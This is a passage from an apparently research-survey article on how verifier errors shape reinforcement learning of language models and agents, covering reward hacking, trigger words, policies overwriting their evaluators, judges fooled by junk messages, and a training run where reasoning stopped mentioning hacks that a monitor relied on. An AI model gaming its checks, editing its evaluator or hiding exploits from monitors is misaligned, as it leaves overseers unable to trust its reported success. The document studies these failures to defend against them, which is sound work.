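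| Output | Example of a fault the loose verifier misses | Wrong outputs accepted, loose | Wrong outputs accepted, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answers | The right number appears early, but the final answer is different | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | The required fields are present, but the values are wrong | 86.9% | 0% |
| Programs | The program prints the expected text instead of returning it | 55.7% | 0% |

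Ray planted the bugs and designed the strict verifiers to catch them, so these rates illustrate the method but don't show how common such bugs are. Tightening the loose verifiers one step at a time gave a more practical result, because a developer can use the counts to decide which repair to make first. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut false acceptances from 100 to 28 out of 120, and then adding a check for contradictory answers removed none of the remaining 28. For tool calls, checking the argument values helped most, cutting false acceptances from 374 to 187 out of 500.

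Ray also ran part of the test on existing software. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all 10 of which mentioned the right value without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test cases, compared with 90 for math-verify. A JSON validator rejected all 80 faulty tool calls because it couldn't parse any of them, so it would have looked perfect if rejections had been counted without also counting unreadable inputs.

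A search that chose from a fixed list of output templates, using only the loose verifier's verdicts, found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for tool calls. In a simple simulation that kept and varied the templates with the highest reward, the loose arithmetic verifier eventually gave an average reward of 0.967, while the strict one accepted only 15.4% of the same outputs. The simulation used no language model, so it shows the effect of selection alone.

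### A second opinion on rejections

During training, a developer can use the more compute-intensive verifier where the simpler one is least reliable. Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one, so Xu and colleagues, in *TinyV*, recheck only the rejections. An answer that the rule checker accepts gets a reward of 1. A model with 1.5 billion parameters compares each rejected answer with the answer key and can overturn the rejection.

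The researchers trained this small model on 159,000 labelled examples, half of which were answers that had been wrongly rejected. It added about 6% to the cost of training. With a 7B policy, the average score over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.82% to 54.46%, and with a policy already specialized in mathematics it rose from 57.17% to 59.97%.

Nearly all of the first gain came from one benchmark of 250 questions, which the researchers chose because their answers are hard to check by rule. The 7B policy's score on this benchmark rose from 58.64% to 68.68%, with a language model as the grader. Its scores on the other three benchmarks changed by between −1.2 and +1.0 points. The rule checker had also made mistakes on the training questions. The method seems to help a policy learn from questions with hard-to-check answers more than it improves the policy's mathematics in general.

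This is the rule in the earlier table that accepts an answer if either check accepts it. Adding the small model to the rule checker can only add acceptances, including the small model's false ones. If the rule checker accepts 90% of right answers and no wrong ones, and the small model accepts 80% of the remaining right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the pair accepts 98% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A policy that learned to produce wrong answers the small model accepts would get them past the pair too. Gupta and Joshi point out that the study doesn't report how often the small model accepts wrong answers.

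Rechecking a sample of cases can also be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that sends about 10% of the rule checker's rejections to a small verifier, uses the results to estimate how often the checker is wrong, and corrects the training update. The correction raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers made the checker reject right answers in certain formats, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with the errors of real checkers.

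### Weighting votes instead of filtering

When a task has no answer key, some developers use the most common answer in a group of rollouts as the key. Using an unreliable verifier to adjust each rollout's weight in this vote can improve the result, but using it to select which rollouts count can ruin it.

Suppose six rollouts answer that the penalty is €600 and two answer €800, and the verifier accepts only one rollout, which answered €800. If only accepted rollouts count, €800 becomes the answer key. If an accepted rollout counts as four votes and any other as one, €600 wins by six votes to five.

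Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the answers that Liao and colleagues' tool-based verifier accepted were correct. Using its verdicts to weight votes still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to filter answers made the results worse.

A more reliable verifier can instead be used to reject the majority answer. In *JURY-RL*, which Gupta and Joshi also cover, the majority answer becomes the key only if a Lean proof supports it. This is a much stronger filter than a verifier that is wrong most of the time it accepts. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for the same model trained on true answers.

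### Choosing cases for people and for replays

Human review is too slow for every rollout, so developers have to choose which ones to review, and they can choose those on which the verifiers disagree. In Kohli's data, when all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, and when at least one dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. The judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs, which contained about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. A person who reviewed all 681 would find about 90% of the errors by reading 68% of the cases, a modest improvement over the 68% of errors expected from reviewing as many cases at random. About 29 errors would remain among the unanimous verdicts.

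Dong and colleagues chose runs for human review this way, but also included some on which their two language models agreed. Reviewing such runs is the only way to find mistakes that both models made.

Choosing the right cases to label can matter more than the number labeled. Training a policy on its own majority answers often ends in collapse, where its samples agree on wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they picked them at random.

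The same reasoning applies to replays, which use computation instead of human time. PCCC-RL already replays a decision more often when it estimates that an error in its prediction would matter. A developer with several verifiers could also replay decisions more often when the verifiers disagree, since a decision that one verifier credits and another doesn't probably has an unreliable score. However, the same verifiers would repeat their mistakes when grading the replay, so settling the disagreement requires a better verifier than those that disagreed.

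### Which verifier is right

Disagreement between verifiers doesn't show which one is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that Liu and colleagues, who developed CompassVerifier, found that most answers on which verifiers disagreed were wrong. Gupta and Joshi take this as a sign that language-model judges accept too many answers. A developer might conclude that it is safe to reject every disputed answer.

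The data behind TinyV suggest the opposite. When a rule checker rejected an answer that two language models accepted, the answer was almost always correct. In Xin's audit, too, every pair was equivalent by construction, so when two verdicts disagreed, the stricter one was always wrong. But the looser verdict was always wrong in Ray's tests of tool calls and programs, because every generated output was faulty.

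These results are compatible because what a disagreement implies about an answer depends on how each verifier tends to err and how often the policy is right. Suppose a rule checker accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, a model accepts 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. If half of the policy's answers are right, only 39% of the answers that the model accepts and the rule checker rejects are right. If 80% of the policy's answers are right, 72% of those disputed answers are right. A method for settling disagreements that works early in training may therefore be wrong later, and a developer needs a labelled sample from the current policy to check it.

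Verifiers that agree can still all be wrong. If they all read only the same part of a rollout, o(y), any combination of their verdicts also depends only on o(y), so no vote or gate can separate a good result from a bad one with the same o(y). The verifiers in Jeffries's study accepted false answers for this reason. Verifiers can also all omit the same requirement. In AppWorld, the duplicate payment requests pass because no test counts the requests.

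A new source of evidence is more useful than another judge. In the contract task, a second model reading the agent's report adds little to the first, but querying the bank can reveal a failed payment that both models would miss.

### When training changes what a monitor reads

Disagreement between two measures is also informative over time, provided that training doesn't optimize for both. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives an example from a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

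Developers often read a model's reasoning to detect reward hacking, because a policy that exploits a check may write openly about doing so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

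If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have caught about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126. It would have caught fewer hacks even though there were more of them, and the number it missed would have quadrupled from about 11 to 46.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden, so that training no longer put direct pressure on it. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure was why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run. The evidence comes from one small run that Google analysed afterwards, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

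Google could detect the change because it measured the solutions as well as the reasoning. If it had relied on the reasoning alone, the falling count would have looked like progress. A developer with several verifiers can keep making this kind of comparison by leaving at least one of them out of the reward. However, the policy then gets no training signal from that verifier, and a developer who repeatedly picks the model version that scores best on it will gradually select for its errors too.

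## How verifier errors change what the agent learns

A verifier that makes mistakes can still train a good policy, depending largely on whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern the policy can learn. Random mistakes are the simpler case, and a short calculation shows their effect.

Let a be the false-positive rate (the share of wrong rollouts accepted) and b the false-negative rate (the share of right rollouts rejected). If acceptance earns a reward of 1, a right rollout earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

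$$J=(1-b)-a=1-a-b$$

Statisticians call J Youden's index. If the policy is right with probability p, the gradient for the score behind p has the same form as in the grounding example:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial s}=p(1-p)\,J$$

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, so random errors multiply the gradient by J.

If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, then J = 0.7. If the policy gets 10 of 100 attempts at the contract task right, the verifier accepts 8 of those and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. Most of the accepted attempts are wrong, but training still improves the policy because a right attempt is eight times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward.

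GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, so in large groups the average advantage of a right rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. In the example, σ is about 0.376, so the difference is 1.86. With a perfect verifier, it would be 1/0.3, or 3.33. The errors therefore weaken GRPO's signal by 44% in this example, rather than 30%.

When J is 0, the verifier accepts correct and incorrect rollouts at the same rate, as if rewards were assigned at random. Updates still change the policy, but in no consistent direction. When J is negative, the verifier accepts incorrect rollouts at a higher rate than correct ones, so training makes correct rollouts rarer.

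The derivation assumes that the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the rollout is right, not on its wording, its format or the task. It describes the average effect of many small updates, so a real run will fluctuate around the prediction. The policy must also be right some of the time, since the gradient is zero when p is 0. If the error rates change during training, J gives only the current direction.

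### How many random errors a policy can tolerate

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out this theory for GRPO and predicts that, as long as J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. With J at 0.5, for example, training should need roughly twice as many steps.

They tested the theory on a 3B model that solved about 12.8% of a set of Python problems before training. They trained it on 10,239 other problems and flipped the test suites' verdicts at random. Each figure in the table is an average of five runs.

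| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly severe for a verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer responses, which their software cut off and scored as zero, adding false negatives.

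The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because of σ. At the start, about 13 programs in 100 are right. The verifier that rejects 70% of right programs accepts about four of them and no wrong ones. The verifier that accepts 70% of wrong programs accepts all 13 right ones and about 61 wrong ones. In the formula, J/σ is more than twice as large for the first verifier, although groups of eight rollouts narrow the gap. Once the policy is mostly right, J/σ is larger for the second verifier. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers give conflicting advice on whether to prioritize avoiding false positives or maximizing J. The formula suggests that avoiding false positives matters most on tasks that the policy usually fails.

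Some policies tolerate far more errors than this. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), who flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, giving a J of 0.2. A 7B Qwen model improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with no rewards flipped. With half of the questions flipped, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts for a J of 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning for a J of 0.4.

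The harm from verifier errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or individual rollouts. When Plesner and colleagues flipped every reward in up to 15% of groups, the best validation reward fell by less than two points. Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's normalization probably explains part of the difference. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, flipping every reward leaves the rewards equal, so the group doesn't affect the update. Flipping only one gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65, so training discourages a correct answer. At a 10% flip rate, 57% of such groups contain at least one flip.

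The prediction that errors don't change the final result has held up less well. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested it by training two small models on school mathematics with injected errors, and reported that the gap in accuracy persisted even with much more computation. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the setup. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts a lasting loss, because the penalty balances the weakened reward before the policy becomes perfect. The runs also lacked clipping, the usual limit on the size of an update, and restoring it in a short test recovered about six points. Random errors can therefore lower final accuracy under the conditions in which developers train.

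Some models improve when J is 0. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that clipping amplifies a useful behavior the Qwen model already has. Another is that its training data included the test problems, since it could complete 54.60% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.80%. Researchers haven't settled the question, which matters because 44 of the survey's 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

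### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A policy can't learn to cause a random error, because nothing it writes makes the error more likely. But systematic errors depend on some property of the output, such as a word or a format, so their rate changes as the policy learns to produce or avoid that property.

Suppose a verifier accepts any answer containing a certain word, and the policy uses the word in 5% of its wrong answers. The false-positive rate starts at 0.05, so J is 0.95 and the verifier looks excellent. If the policy learns to use the word every time, the false-positive rate rises to 1 and J falls to 0.

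In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into the verifier for a simple task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers. They trained a Qwen model and an OLMo model, whose accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% with a correct verifier.

| Error built into the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Delay, while the policy learned to avoid the mark |
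| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Plateau below normal accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

Both models got around the ban on English, Qwen by switching to Chinese and OLMo by inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector. The verifier rejected almost every correct answer at first, but accuracy recovered because the policy could still earn the reward by solving the problem. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't earn any reward there and learns nothing about that subject.

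The false positives were more harmful. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct, almost every rollout passed by about step 50. The rewards within each group were then equal, so the policy stopped learning before it had mastered the arithmetic.

The two trigger words earned the same reward but had very different effects. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for the correct verifier. The policy could have added either word to an ordinary solution without changing the arithmetic, and it did roughly that with "Certainly". When the trigger was "python", however, it wrote something resembling a program, followed by an invented output. For example, it gave −33.0534 for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. Training can reinforce only what the policy already produces, and the policy presumably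 already associated "python" with code.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They calculate every rollout's advantage from the correct verdicts, then average it over the rollouts that contain the trigger. In a group of four with one right answer, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58, as in the contract task. A trigger's conditional advantage is about 0.58 if it appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong answers.

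They then repeated the experiment with many short phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative, and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage could also spread, because training on correct answers made them more common. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out before the policy could exploit them.

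Gupta and Joshi mention another trigger that worked only half the time, which the policy didn't learn to exploit. But the size of the reward can't explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python". That difference came from whether the rewarded behaviour was compatible with solving the task.

A verifier with a lower initial error rate can do more damage to training, so a developer who compares verifiers by that rate may choose the more harmful one. In one experiment, halving the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, so that it accepted errors in only one direction, made training go worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo. The narrower range probably taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

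These experiments use artificial errors in a simple task. Real verifiers can have several weaknesses at once, and what triggers them may be harder to find. In Zhang's MBPP experiment, for example, weak tests inflated the reward but did not measurably harm what small models learned.

Errors that a policy can't trigger may still do harm if they match its existing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the key with a model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of the key lowered average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of it lowered accuracy by 9.8 points. The 9.8-point drop understates the harm of a completely wrong key, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

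Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of verifier errors determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and the error rate determines how severe the effect is. The policy's existing behavior and the training setup also matter, which helps explain why the same kind of error can ruin one model and barely affect another.

### Model judges and checks that the policy can edit

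Policies have found exploitable errors in language-model judges on their own. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to accept responses that opened like reasoning, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs ended up as just an opening phrase. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty responses, which the judge accepted. This behavior became fixed within about 170 steps.

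Other judges fail more slowly or not at all. When researchers planted eight biases in judges that scored answers against a list of criteria, policies exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. Gupta and Joshi also report that Huang and colleagues' policy learned to fool a judge that writes out its verdict, but not one that only outputs a classification.

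A judge's accuracy before training is a rough guide to whether training with it will help. In one comparison, judges that were right at most 81% of the time left the policy worse than before training, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. But measuring accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't detect a trigger that the set doesn't contain.

The risk is greater when the policy can edit the check. Wu and Tang (2026) trained models on programming tasks in which they could overwrite the evaluator. The policies' first attempts failed, and they went back to trying to solve the tasks. Later they tried again to overwrite the evaluator and succeeded, most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. One small model ended up exploiting the evaluator in 99.9% of rollouts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

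Earlier training can make reward hacking more likely. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) first trained six models to imitate example solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models that skipped the imitation stage also learned to hack, but their true performance only levelled off.

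Verifier errors may also affect the agent's behavior beyond the task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) reported that models that learned to hack their rewards became misaligned more broadly.

### Evidence from tool-using agents

Most of these experiments involve a single written answer. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of an exploit during training for agents that call tools. The benchmark is set in a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, calendars and shopping.

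Gaia2's verifier compares every change the agent makes with a list of required changes. It checks that fixed values, such as an email's identifier, match exactly, and uses a language model to judge free text. It also checks that the actions came in an acceptable order and, where it matters, at the right time. In search tasks, the only required action is a message to the user containing the answer, so the reward depends almost entirely on the language model's judgment.

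When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complicated strings of code. The message gave the user no information, but it overwhelmed the judge, which accepted it. They stopped the exploit by adding a second judgement on whether the message had a suitable style. They don't report how often the exploit occurred, so the case shows that an agent can find such a weakness but not how likely it is to do so.

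They also tested their verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled. Of the runs it accepted, 99% were successful, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model that judged the whole run at once. These runs came from agents attempting the benchmark, not from a policy trained to satisfy the verifier. The 99% is therefore a good sign for the benchmark's scores, but we can't use it to predict what verifier errors a policy would find after thousands of attempts.

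Models vary widely in how often they exploit their graders without further training. Gupta and Joshi report exploit rates from 0% to 22.3% across 13 leading models on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gives agents tool-use tasks graded by scripts. Hardening the environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task completion rate. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the model produces it, so a model that already exploits a flawed check in a fifth of its attempts gives training many exploits to reinforce.

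*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) links flawed checks to training results. A model trained on 3,500 command-line tasks drawn at random from an unfiltered collection scored clearly lower on average than the researchers' own model. In some tasks, an agent could earn the reward from a leaked answer or because the verifier omitted a necessary check. In others, correct work failed because the reference answer was wrong or a test was too specific. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verifiers, because the two models also trained on different tasks.

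The other study, *Dose–Response of Verifier Flaws in Synthetic Agentic RL Environments*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2027, deliberately varied the flaws. Abrich reports that making half of the training verifiers too permissive cut the agent's measured true capability by 7 points. The environments were synthetic, so the loss could be larger or smaller in real applications.

Gupta and Joshi write that training studies of agentic verification "do not yet exist". That is a little too strong, because Gaia2 and the PCCC-RL experiment with corrupted labels both trained tool-using agents. The claim is understandable, since their search ended in September 2026, Gaia2 mentions its training runs only briefly in an appendix to a benchmark paper, and PCCC-RL was about credit assignment. The field still lacks a body of controlled studies with several models, realistic tools and naturally occurring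 flaws.

Abrich proposes one such study for the duplicate payment requests in AppWorld. Researchers would train one policy on the original tests and another on the repaired tests, using the same amount of computation for each, and count duplicate requests during training. If duplicates became more common only with the original tests, the missing count would be an exploitable error. If duplicates stayed equally rare with both sets of tests, the missing count would resemble the weak tests in MBPP.

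### Remedies and their tested range

If a developer knows both error rates, the reward itself can be corrected:

$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{J}$$

With a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, an accepted rollout gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Correct rollouts then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and wrong ones average 0. The errors cancel out on average, but dividing by a small J increases the random variation in the rewards.

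GRPO's normalization cancels any fixed shift or change of scale in the rewards, so it would undo this correction. The published methods therefore apply their corrections after normalizing. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics with learned reward models. Cai and colleagues' correction, which needs only the false-negative rate, failed on wrong answer keys built from a model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can exploit, and both assume that error rates don't depend on what the policy writes.

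Replacing the verifier with a more accurate one has brought only small gains where the original's errors were mostly rejections of right answers. xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed set of answers, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. Checking answers first by rule and then with a model added 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%.

Training a judge to reject the tricks that have fooled it can prevent a collapse. In one experiment, this reduced the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and eliminated all eight collapses seen on two datasets. But a new search still found text that made the retrained judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. The experiment also covered only one pairing of policy and judge, so a stronger policy might find the remaining weaknesses.

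Developers can also repair the tasks and examples before training, though this fixes only the flaws that somebody looked for. In the MBPP experiment, fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives that the audit predicted. Removing the examples that earned a reward without solving the task stopped Khalifa and colleagues' models from inheriting reward hacking.

A trusted verifier that is impractical to run at every update may still help if training uses it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their flawed verifier and a correct one. When they used the correct verifier once every 10 steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step.

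In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the correct verifier. This works only if the trusted verifier is correct, and checking half of all training steps is a lot to require when that verifier is a person.

Wu and Tang instead looked for signs of hacking inside the model. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with shortcuts and reduced the advantage of rollouts that showed it strongly. The share of rollouts that exploited the evaluator fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method needs access to the model's internals, and they tested it on a single exploit.

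The most direct defence against an agent that edits its evaluator is to run the evaluator where the agent can't reach it, as SWE-Bench Pro V2 does by testing submitted code in a fresh container. None of the surveyed training studies tests isolation on its own, so its effect on learning is unmeasured. If it had no gaps, isolation would have prevented the exploit that Wu and Tang's models used, but not the one in Gaia2, where the agent influenced the judge only through the message it was supposed to write.

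## Whether verified success tracks the quality of the work

Verified success, the share of rollouts that the verifiers accept, usually rises during training. The agent may be doing better work, or it may be getting more bad work past the verifiers, and we can't tell which from this figure alone.

Suppose that 40% of an agent's outputs are good, and that the verifier accepts 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. Of 100 outputs, it accepts 38 good ones and 12 bad ones, so half pass and 76% of the passes are good. After more training, 80% pass. If the verifier still accepts 95% of good outputs, that rise could have happened in either of these ways:

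| Stage | Good outputs | Bad outputs accepted | Verified success | Good outputs among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 20% | 50% | 76% |
| After, if the work improved | 80% | 20% | 80% | 95% |
| After, if the agent learned to trigger errors | 40% | 70% | 80% | 47.5% |

Let g be the share of good outputs, and let a and b again be the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates. Verified success is then

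$$V=(1-b)\,g+a\,(1-g)=a+J\,g$$

where J is 1 − a − b. A developer observes only V, which tracks g as long as a and b stay the same. Training can change both.

To find out whether verified success tracks quality, someone has to judge a sample of the outputs the verifier scored, without relying on the verifier, and repeat this as training proceeds. Judging outputs the verifier accepted gives the share that are good, and judging some it rejected shows whether it is discarding good work.

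### Patches that pass but wouldn't be merged

METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, published a human comparison of this kind in March 2026. It asked people who maintain the code whether they would merge patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified.

Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The automatic grader had accepted 265 of them and rejected the other 31. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes. When they requested changes, they gave the main reason.

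Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only about 68%. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

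Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for bad ones that they accept. Suppose maintainers accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, and merge 34% of a set. Then about 41% of the set is good, but dividing by 0.68 gives 50%. The models' adjusted rates may therefore be somewhat too high.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. These are ordinary false positives, since a more thorough test suite could have caught them. Maintainers objected to the code quality of other patches, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Passing these patches is a specification error, because the tests were never meant to measure style.

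The difference affects how progress looks from one model to the next. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, more patches passed the tests, but the share that maintainers would merge barely rose, so the test results overstated the improvement. Many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now failed on quality instead. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the test results missed much of the improvement because most of it was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

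METR found weaker evidence that the gap is widening. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the benchmark when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn the difference had the opposite sign.

METR made the review more lenient by removing leftover debugging files from the patches and asking maintainers to overlook missing tests. The review was also harsher than usual because each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so 24 points isn't an estimate for current agents.

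METR counted every patch that failed the grader as unmergeable. Maintainers reviewed 31 of these patches, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. With so few cases, the true share of problems with a valid patch that failed the grader could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audits of the same benchmark also found many tests that reject correct work.

### When the agent writes a whole program

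The human patches for SWE-bench Verified in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write entire programs using a test suite as their guide. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000).

Each task has a written specification and two test suites. The agent can run the visible suite as often as it likes, and these tests check one feature at a time. The hidden suite combines the same features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test runs one query that does both. The specification already requires these combinations, and the reference program passes both suites. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

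$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Almost all agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of about 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores under all three strategies the researchers used to refine programs.

The largest gaps between visible and hidden test pass rates grew with program size. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

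According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the detailed results, the figure is about 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The average gap also grew, but the 28-point figure doesn't describe a typical run. Code size is also a rough predictor of the gap, with an R² of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

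More capable models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some. Zhao and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, so this comparison is also rough.

They call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and take any positive value to mean that the agent gamed the tests. One agent clearly did this by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs. But a program with only ordinary bugs would also have a gap. If each feature works in 95% of situations, independently of the others, a test of one feature will pass 95% of the time, and a test that needs three features will pass about 86% of the time. The gap therefore measures how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the cause.

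The typical gap stayed above zero as agents kept refining their programs against the visible tests, and for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex it clearly grew in the later steps. An agent can fix a failing visible test by patching that one feature while leaving the connections between features broken. No model's weights changed in these experiments, but keeping whatever scores best on a fixed test suite puts pressure on the result similar to that of training.

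### Passes and shortcuts during training

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) studied the same question in reinforcement learning. They trained a version of Qwen-Turbo on software repairs, using test suites as the reward, both with and without a monitor that looks for shortcuts.

The monitor checks a log of the agent's commands, network connections, opened files and edits for patterns such as searching online for the project's original fix. Training penalizes rollouts that match one of these patterns. The researchers call a success *clean* if the patch passes the tests and the rollout doesn't trigger the monitor. Verified success includes both clean successes and those that triggered the monitor.

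| Benchmark | Verified success, no monitor | Clean success, no monitor | Verified success, with monitor | Clean success, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 40.2% | 61.1% | 60.5% |

On all three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor passed more often but had fewer clean successes. Only 58% of its passes were clean, compared with 99% for the model trained with the monitor. A developer who chose between the two by verified success would have picked the one that relied more on shortcuts. Late in the unmonitored run, clean success dropped sharply while the pass rate stayed high, so a developer watching only the pass rate would have had no reason to stop training.

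The model trained with the monitor learned to avoid the monitor's patterns, so the monitor is not an independent judge of that model, and any shortcut missing from its list counts as clean. The unmonitored model had no incentive to avoid those patterns. The finding that the tests rewarded many shortcuts is therefore more reliable than the finding that the monitor removed nearly all of them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report describes a similar effect in a small training run, where direct pressure on the model's written reasoning led it to leave more of its hacks unmentioned, although actions are harder to disguise than words. A maintainer might also reject a patch that counts as clean.

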